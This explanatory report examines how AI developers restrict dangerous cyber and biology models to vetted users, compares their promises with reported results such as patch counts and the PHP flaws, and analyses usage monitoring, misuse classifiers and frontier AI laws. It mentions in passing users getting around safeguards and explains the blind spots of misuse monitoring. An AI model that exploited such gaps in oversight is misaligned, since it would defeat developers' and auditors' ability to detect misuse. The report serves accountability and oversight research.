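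The recorded responses have been incomplete. A Maryland court upheld the exclusion of evidence in a Baltimore case, but the city's police kept using cell-site simulators. New Orleans suspended its live facial recognition alerts, but officers continued to send photos to the network that had issued them. The city council never voted on the proposal to legalise live use. Chicago closed its risk-scoring programme only after scoring hundreds of thousands of people.

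## What do AI developers promise for dangerous capabilities, and what has been reported since?

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

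Restricted access means releasing a model only to users who pass the developer's checks or accept special conditions. Developers use it for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protection and attack. Like a police force asking for a phone tracker, the developer promises a use that almost nobody would oppose. But the developer also decides who gets the model, without a council vote.

### Promises for cyber defence

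The developers argue that defenders need a head start. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. OpenAI therefore offered its most capable models to vetted defenders first, along with $10 million in credits (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many rivals would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release their models without safeguards. If these forecasts are right, withholding access from everyone would give defenders less time to prepare before they faced the same capability.

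OpenAI also admitted that it can be hard to tell a defender from an attacker. Someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to repair the code or break into a system that runs it. An auditor who read that request in a use log would learn little about the user's purpose, as with a police search labelled "investigation".

In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of a specialised security model, which it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It later divided access into two levels under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for tasks such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

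The largest promise came in September, when OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders with few resources, including water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). According to the same announcement, the 2,000 organisations and workspaces already approved for Daybreak include defence and law enforcement organisations. Police forces also have computers to defend, but the announcement doesn't break down use by type of organisation, so the share that goes to protecting water is unknown.

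### Promises for biology

Biological knowledge that helps develop vaccines may also help someone build a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can obstruct legitimate research. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets selected institutions use a less restricted version of its services after the company considers their biosafety and security controls.

The company also offers GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. At launch, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* says such systems could eventually help organisations make breakthroughs "that wouldn't otherwise be possible, with a much higher rate of success".

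In May 2026, OpenAI began sponsoring access for outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness, and offered federal agencies early access, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026). In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI says it aims to give an advantage to the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats.

Organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models for biology must describe their proposed uses, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI could compare these written promises with what applicants later do.

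| Release | Capability and named use | Who gets access | Number or date promised | Reported since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026 | Finding flaws, to speed up cyber defence | Vetted users | $10 million in credits | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in Daybreak by September |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Finding and exploiting flaws, to secure critical software | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations, a public report within 90 days | Report on day 45; about 150 more organisations from June; 629 open-source flaws patched by November |
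| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense, May 2026 | Biological reasoning, to prepare for pandemics | Vetted developers and government partners | None in the stated aim | No measured benefit in the launch material |
| OpenAI, Patch the Planet, June 2026 | Finding and fixing flaws, to help open-source projects | Security engineers and participating projects | Further technical reports, with no date | First fixes in June; two critical PHP flaws fixed in October |
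| OpenAI, Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | Finding and fixing flaws, to protect essential services | Defenders with few resources, starting in the United States | $1 billion, with a target of six months | Target date falls in March 2027 |

### Which promises can an outsider check?

Anthropic's promise to report within 90 days is the easiest to check. The deadline was 6 July, and the first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out on 22 May. The promised $4 million in donations is nearly as easy to check, because Anthropic named the recipients and they could confirm the payments. But Anthropic promised "up to" $100 million in credits, so it would have kept that promise even if its partners had used only $5 million. The May report contains no figure for the credits used.

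OpenAI's $1 billion pledge has a target date, but it is unclear what counts towards the total. One passage of the announcement includes training, technical support and partnerships, while another includes only subsidised access. OpenAI also sets the price of its own models, which partly determines the size of the subsidy. An auditor in March 2027 would learn more from how many water utilities used the models and what they repaired than from the dollar total.

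Both companies promised to help find and fix flaws in important software. An outsider can check individual fixes, but neither company set a target, so a single fix would technically keep the promise. Anthropic's hope of giving defenders "a durable advantage" is harder to test, because nobody has defined how to measure that advantage. For GPT-Rosalind, an auditor would have to compare research done with the model to similar research without it, and the promised breakthroughs might take years.

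### How many flaws were fixed?

By May, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not report how many of those the partners had fixed. It reported that Mozilla, while testing the model, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Better figures exist for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes the results on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May counts to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts. The May total for candidate flaws comes from the progress report.

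| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 12% figure is a little unfair to the programme because it includes reports that maintainers had only just received. A fairer measure would count only the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them after more than five months. The actual shortfall may be smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the reports were probably wrong.

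The security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic had already given reasons for the low count, including that most reports were still within the usual 90 days maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, and that some overloaded maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November the 90 days had passed for the reports made before Schneier wrote, but some maintainers may still have been overloaded.

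The same May report suggests that patching is limited more by people than by models. Companies had used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The report doesn't give the severity of those flaws, so they may have been easier to fix. Still, many defenders may need engineers more than access to a secret model.

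OpenAI has written that reports of flaws, "on their own, do not protect anyone", and a patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic's count covers fixes that maintainers have released, but the company warns that many users may not have installed them.

### Can outsiders trust the counts?

Anthropic hires outside security firms to check some of the candidate flaws. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. The confirmed total includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws reported to maintainers had not gone through this check.

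Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the project's findings almost five months after it began. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as high or critical. Eighteen of the flaws already had patches when Anthropic reported them, so reporting them brought almost no benefit.

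Garrity also doubted the rate of confirmed flaws, because more findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates (247) than fixed (202). That comparison is weaker evidence, since a duplicate is often a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and real flaws can go unfixed for a long time.

The findings come from a ledger in which Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding's details, which is a string of characters computed from them. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details haven't changed. Withdrawn findings stay on the list, so the company can't delete its mistakes unnoticed. A police force could likewise publish a hash of its confidential use log before an audit, so that the auditor could check that the log hadn't been altered since.

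But the ledger has gaps. In November it held 7,349 entries, about one for every five candidate flaws. Its commitment dates came from Anthropic's own records. Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so delays in updating it may explain much of the difference. In June VulnCheck had noticed that a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, named in Anthropic's first account of the project, was missing, as were the details of ten findings whose 90 days had passed. The FreeBSD flaw was on Anthropic's public list by November.

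### The PHP flaws

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pairs the company's models with engineers who check every finding before a maintainer sees it and help write the fix, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the security firm's engineers filed 51 issues and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in the first week. Maintainers had already fixed 19 of the 51 issues when the programme was announced, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. That share is much higher than Anthropic's, although these projects had agreed to take part and had engineers helping them.

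The programme's most prominent success so far concerns PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on somebody else's web server. One could be triggered when a request used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, corrupting the server's memory in a way an attacker could exploit.

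People had found the first signs of this problem without Patch the Planet. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed it in 2024 while fixing another issue from an outside audit. At the time, nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team developed several fixes, each with drawbacks, and couldn't agree on one. Work stalled for months, which the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

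The security firm Calif began an audit for Patch the Planet on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported more ways to attack it on 24 August. The fix became the Foundation's top security priority. AI helped show that a known problem was dangerous, which seems to have ended two years of indecision.

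According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Calif drew different lessons from the discovery. OpenAI presented it as evidence that advanced AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif emphasised that it had used only generally available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. If Calif is right, the restricted programme's main contribution was to pay experts to look. The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but PHP's advisory credits Calif, Wiz and OpenAI for the two flaws.

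Calif's account also supports the developers' case for urgency. Three teams found the same weakness within two weeks, and at least two of them used a model that attackers could also get. A criminal group with enough knowledge of PHP might have found it next.

### The race to patch PHP

Defenders nearly lost their head start when the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the Foundation accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the agreed secrecy. British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, several security companies saw attempted attacks before the patches came out.

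On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass website hacks had been largely averted.

By December, people in the industry were asking whether they had overreacted, as Irei (2026) discusses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. A quiet October doesn't show whether they had, because attackers may have had few good ways in, or defenders may have patched and disconnected their servers just in time. Auditors of predictive policing have the same difficulty when a patrol reaches a street and no burglary follows.

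*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix. An auditor who had counted the October flaws as fixed would have had to reopen the entry.

The PHP case doesn't show how often such audits succeed. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the number of audits under the programme, including those that found nothing serious. The Foundation gives some indication of the work involved in handling reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. That is about seven such reports for each published flaw, though the count includes reports from outside OpenAI's programme.

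### How could an auditor check a scientific discovery?

The kind of breakthrough OpenAI hopes GPT-Rosalind will produce would be harder to check than a software fix. For example, a developer might announce that its model has discovered a new enzyme, and a university team might reply that it had already found the same enzyme but hadn't yet published it.

Both accounts could be true, because two groups searching the same public databases can find the same enzyme. The model's instructions and logs would help show how much people had steered it. The realised benefit would be smaller if the team was about to publish, even if the model had worked unaided. The discovery couldn't count as a medical benefit until somebody learned what the enzyme did.

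Even an undisputed discovery would be weak evidence of how often the model makes discoveries, because the developer chooses which search to announce. The result would be impressive if the developer had run only one search, but much less so if a hundred others had found nothing.

### Are the successes typical?

Critics have good reason to suspect that developers select their success stories. Anthropic itself calls the examples in its May report "illustrative". Even an honest developer has to be somewhat selective, because describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so the detailed stories tend to be about flaws already fixed. Counts of unfixed flaws don't have this problem, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them when they made its programme look slow.

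Some of the selected stories are still good evidence of what the tools can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and that five of the six registered Firefox entries were then withdrawn. If those teams had planned to use that flaw, several people already knew about it, and it was a real danger. But contestants disclose their methods to the software's maker, so Mozilla would probably have learned of the flaw that week anyway, and finding it early may have gained a few days.

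Other successes fall outside the original promise. At one partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. In its April announcement, Anthropic anticipated work such as finding flaws and testing defences, not catching fraud. Few people would object to this use, but if banks came to use the model mostly for fraud checks, their use of it would no longer support the case for giving them a powerful hacking tool.

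Outsiders have confirmed some of what the models can do. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart access to an earlier security model so they could test its capabilities and safeguards. Such tests can show that a model is powerful enough to be worth restricting, but not how approved organisations use it. For that information, the public still depends mostly on the companies and their partners.

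OpenAI has asked participants to share what they discover. If it also asked how many searches they ran and how many found nothing, it could report a success rate without revealing any unfixed flaws.

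## Can anyone see what AI models are used for?

When police search a licence-plate network, a log records who searched, when and for what stated reason. AI models have no single log of this kind. One company may train a model, another may run it on its servers and a third may build it into a product, and each sees a different part of how the model is used.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about deployed AI into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers which companies and industries use a model, and how heavily. The model's host, the company whose servers run it, usually has this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product, such as screening job applications. Both the product's developer and the host receive it, although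 customers often expect the host not to look at it. Impact and incident information covers what happened as a result, including accidents, near misses and effects on jobs. Researchers mostly have to gather this from incident reports, surveys and economic statistics.

For example, the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo can see which exercises people do, and OpenAI can see how much text passes through its model, but neither can tell from those records whether people can use the language outside the app. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, the host and the provider of the product, so it has most of the usage records, but it still doesn't know what people do after they close the window.

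An auditor checking a promise needs to connect all three kinds. To find out whether a model restricted to defenders made software safer, the auditor would need to know which organisations used it, what they asked it to do and whether they then fixed anything. Ziosi and colleagues list this linking as an open problem. They describe current practice as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised, although American and European guidance for frontier AI calls for monitoring after release. They also warn that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicised incidents rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

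In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues complained that governments had to rely on whatever information developers volunteered. They proposed national registries in which developers would describe each model's functions, summarise how they monitor it after release, and check the entry twice a year. That would give an auditor a dated statement to work from, like the written policies in Oakland and Seattle, but a summary of monitoring methods wouldn't show how often a model is used for each purpose.

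### How developers summarise conversations without reading them

Developers receive far too many conversations for their staff to read, and many are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to deal with both problems by having its Claude models read the conversations.

Suppose someone asks Claude why customers can't log in to a shop's website. A model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out names and other private details. The answer might be "fix a login error on a website". Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the answers whose numbers are closest. A model looks at a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. There can be thousands of groups, so the system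 sorts them into broader ones, and login errors might end up under web development. Analysts can then browse the groups on a kind of map that shows how large each group is or how often Claude refused the request.

To protect privacy, the system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives an example minimum of 50 conversations. Another model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information.

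Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost should not stop a developer from finding out what people do with its model.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has let outsiders use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team chose its own questions and received results based on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, without seeing any of them. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, accuracy, company secrets and anything that might help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say in what the teams published.

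The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. None of the three teams set out to check whether promised uses were taking place. But the pilot shows that a developer can let outsiders query its records without handing over the records.

The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, which are hard to spot when nobody can read the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on a public set of conversations, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford data because it suspected the question was badly worded.

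### The latest usage figures

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from one week, 5 to 12 February. The sample contained one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled a small share of conversations every day over a period that included April and May.

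The June edition sorts conversations by what Claude produced. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% documents or reports, and 11% guidance. About a sixth produced code or other technical work. About 35% of these conversations were for personal use on weekdays, and just under half at weekends. The figures exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the company has studied separately using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

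In November, Anthropic released a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions.

OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied 1.58 million ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that all the messages came from adults with consumer accounts. About 70% were unrelated to work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. In 40% of the messages, the user asked ChatGPT to produce something or complete a task, and only 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflections.

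Those shares are now more than a year old. OpenAI has since published data on messages sent up to September 2026, including monthly shares by type of work activity. Its consumer figures still omit a lot of professional use. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, which leaves out business and education accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI acknowledges that it therefore understates use for work and study.

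These studies are good evidence of what ordinary customers do. They are less useful for comparing the two companies, because Anthropic's June figures are based on whole conversations, classified by what Claude produced, while OpenAI's 2025 figures are based on single messages, classified by what the user wanted.

### What the categories hide

None of the published categories separates attack from defence. A program that tests whether a software flaw can be exploited counts as code, whether its author works for a water company or is planning to blackmail the company. "Data analysis" could mean comparing flu vaccines or looking for ways to make a virus spread faster.

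Dangerous uses are probably also too rare to appear in the results. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million conversations involve serious misuse. A random sample of 250,000, the size each team had in the pilot, would contain two or three of them on average. Even if these were almost identical, they would fall far short of a 50-conversation minimum, so the system would drop them or merge them into a larger, more innocent group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

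Better privacy protection will make the rare uses an auditor might want to know about even harder to see. Before publishing the pilot data, Anthropic asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it. They couldn't, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company therefore plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. That is a sensible response to the privacy risk, but it will hide more of the uses that few people share.

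Some studies remove misuse more directly. When OpenAI studied how new users' habits develop, it left out everyone it had banned. Those are the people most likely to have misused ChatGPT, though leaving them out makes sense for a study of adoption. In Anthropic's pilot, staff altered or removed groups of conversations that made up about 3% to 4% of each study, in some cases because the summaries described how users had got around safeguards. The company shared most of the other groups that described misuse, and it told the researchers why it had changed or withheld the rest.

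The summaries can also make ordinary use look worse than it is. Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly, and according to the appendix, legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to. Anthropic advises against using these groups to measure how common a harm is and instead recommends fixed categories, with an option for conversations in which nothing notable happened.

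### What do misuse reports count?

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes the minimum group size and can trace results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then read suspicious conversations. This is how the company found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no individual conversation broke its rules.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask developers for misuse statistics such as the number of requests declined and accounts closed. These totals count only what a developer noticed and acted on, so they leave out undetected misuse. They also don't show whether anyone was harmed or whether a banned user moved to another model. One spammer with 50 accounts can add 50 to the number of accounts closed.

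A rise in the totals could mean more misuse or better detection. Stein and colleagues also point out that a reporting duty may encourage developers to detect less, since they would then have less to report. Publishing details can also help attackers.

The filters that flag harmful conversations also make mistakes, both flagging harmless conversations and missing harmful ones. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Yet the filters flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. A missed conversation doesn't necessarily mean the user got what they wanted, because the model may have refused. But the errors over security questions matter for an audit of cyber defence, because defenders routinely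 ask such questions.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier performs poorly when misuse is rare. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 cases of misuse in 100 million conversations, a classifier catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
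| Total | 100,899 | 99,899,101 | 100,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are misuse, with about 111 false alarms for each real case. Reading all of them at two minutes each would take one person nearly two years of full-time work. A large developer could staff this review, but the reviewers would read about 100,000 conversations that involved no misuse.

For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about nine in every million ordinary conversations. London's live facial recognition has a lower rate, about three false alerts per million faces. But misuse, unlike a person's identity, is a judgment on which two careful people can disagree.

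A second classifier would help. If it kept 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, 810 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag questions about network security, the second will keep many of the first one's false alarms.

Estimating the amount of misuse is harder than finding cases to act on. In principle, an auditor can subtract the expected false alarms from the total, leaving about 900 real cases, and divide by 0.9 to get 1,000. But this works only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the rate is really 0.101%, there will be another 1,000 false alarms, and the estimate will more than double.

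Reading a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations would be better. The auditor could expect to find about nine real cases, enough to estimate roughly how many the classifier caught. The 100 cases it missed are among almost 100 million unflagged conversations. If the auditor read a random 1,000 of those and found no misuse, they could conclude from the rule of three only that the classifier had probably missed fewer than 300,000 cases.

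### How does this compare with a police log?

A police officer usually has to state a reason for a search, but most chatbot users never state a purpose, so the developer has to infer it. In some ways the developer has better evidence, because a whole conversation can reveal much more than a log entry of "investigation" picked from a menu, and users don't write their conversations to satisfy an auditor.

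Users can lie to a chatbot about their purpose as easily as officers can enter a false reason in a search form. They can also split a project into harmless-looking requests and send them to several models, so that no single developer sees all of it. OpenAI has acknowledged that an attacker's request can look just like a defender's. Restricted access helps when applicants must first describe their plans.

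Records of AI use are also harder to obtain than police search logs. Reporters got the police logs through public-records laws, which generally don't cover private companies. Tamkin and colleagues admit that developers face competitive pressure not to publish usage data, even when publication would be in the public interest, because rivals could learn about their customers. But a developer has less reason to disguise a user's misuse than an officer has to disguise his own, although it may still want to avoid reporting an embarrassing amount of misuse.

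Publishing people's conversations with AI models would be far worse than publishing a police log. The conversations include details about illnesses, debts and arguments with spouses, and a complete public record of them would itself be a surveillance tool. An auditor should therefore usually ask for counts, and for access to a few conversations under strict conditions, instead of the whole record.

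### Whose use is missing?

The studies of Claude's users largely leave out business customers. The original Clio results and the 2026 pilot both excluded business accounts and everyone who connects their own software to Claude. The June Economic Index includes software connections that go directly through Anthropic, but not those that go through another company's cloud service.

For safety checks, Anthropic also runs Clio on some of the traffic from customers' software, but it excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. A bank or hospital has good reasons to want such an agreement. However, the partners in Project Glasswing and the members of Daybreak are mostly organisations, so studies of consumers probably miss the uses that the developers promised.

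Outsiders know even less about what happens inside the developers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working about six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so the company can't rely on its staff to read it all. Some of these employees have started building tools to keep track of their agents.

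Anthropic chose to publish those figures, which measure hours and output such as code, sales and contracts. They don't show how much of the agents' work served any particular purpose. If a company uses a model only internally, it also has no outside customers who could check its account against their own experience, as open-source maintainers can when a developer says it helped fix their code.

Nobody has a full record of how people use open-weight models. When a company runs one on rented servers, the cloud provider may have some usage data. But someone who runs a model on their own hardware doesn't have to share usage records with anyone. Stein and colleagues expect that it would be hard to collect data from many small hosts.

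The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the gap stays that size, a hacking ability that a developer restricts to vetted users in April could be available for anyone to download by November. Use of a downloaded model would leave no record with the developer, so an auditor would have to rely on surveys and reports of attacks, and even a thorough investigation of an attack might not reveal which model the attacker used. Beneficial uses, such as a volunteer repairing a hospital's software, would be just as hard to count.

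## What would an audit of a frontier AI release look like?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers holds most of the records an auditor would need. Yet none of the main AI laws in the United States or the EU requires anyone to compare those records with what the developer promised.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A release to selected partners appears to count as deployment, because the law covers any model that a developer makes available to others for use, unless the main purpose of sharing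 it is to develop or evaluate the model.

A developer could satisfy this duty by writing "cyber defence", and it doesn't have to report later how customers used the model. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only if they concern catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. A company that said its model was for defenders, knowing that most customers used it for something else, might not break that ban. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

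New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It requires developers to publish intended uses and restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and a model card with the necessary items is enough (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A state office may write rules to implement the Act (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Such rules could perhaps make developers describe intended uses precisely enough to test.

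Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with those that rely on developers' own reports. But the auditors check whether a company followed its published framework for managing catastrophic risks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). They could confirm that a developer had followed every safeguard against cyberattacks without learning whether any water utility had used the model.

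The EU's AI Act requires some reporting after release, and Stein and colleagues point to its articles on performance metrics and serious incidents. Those articles apply to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and the Commission has proposed postponing the rules for these systems. For general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to document the tasks a model is meant to perform. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to monitor them for signs of serious risk after release. Neither the Act's rules for general-purpose models nor the code requires developers to count uses by purpose.

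A closer precedent is a Canadian federal directive, in force since 2019, that requires publication of how effectively an automated decision system meets programme objectives (quoted in Shen, Tao and colleagues, *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, 2023). The directive covers the government's own systems, so it doesn't apply to a developer's promise about a cyber model, but a legislature could impose a similar duty on developers.

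### Could federal law override the states?

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill would require frontier developers to publish intended uses, and large frontier developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time.

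Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it. The verifier would therefore have to judge what good the model was likely to do. Because the assessments would be ongoing, it could later replace this forecast with evidence of actual benefits, but the July summary includes no requirement to do so.

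The July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what that version targets. States could still regulate the companies that deploy and use AI and set rules for state purchases. A state could therefore probably require an audit of promised uses as a condition of buying the model.

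None of this was law by late November. The bill had gone to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated summary, with the full text still to come. Senators were negotiating a separate bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that they had published no text by mid-September.

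### From the promise to the consequence

Suppose a regulator could order an audit, and a developer wanted to offer a powerful cyber model to vetted defenders. The developer would file its promises before release. Michigan's police wrote down their promise about terrorism, but the public didn't see it for nine years. A testable promise needs a number, a unit and a period, such as "at least 90% of sessions in the first three months will be defensive". This example would also need a definition of "defensive" and a list of the uses that would count against it. That list would be new work for many developers, because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

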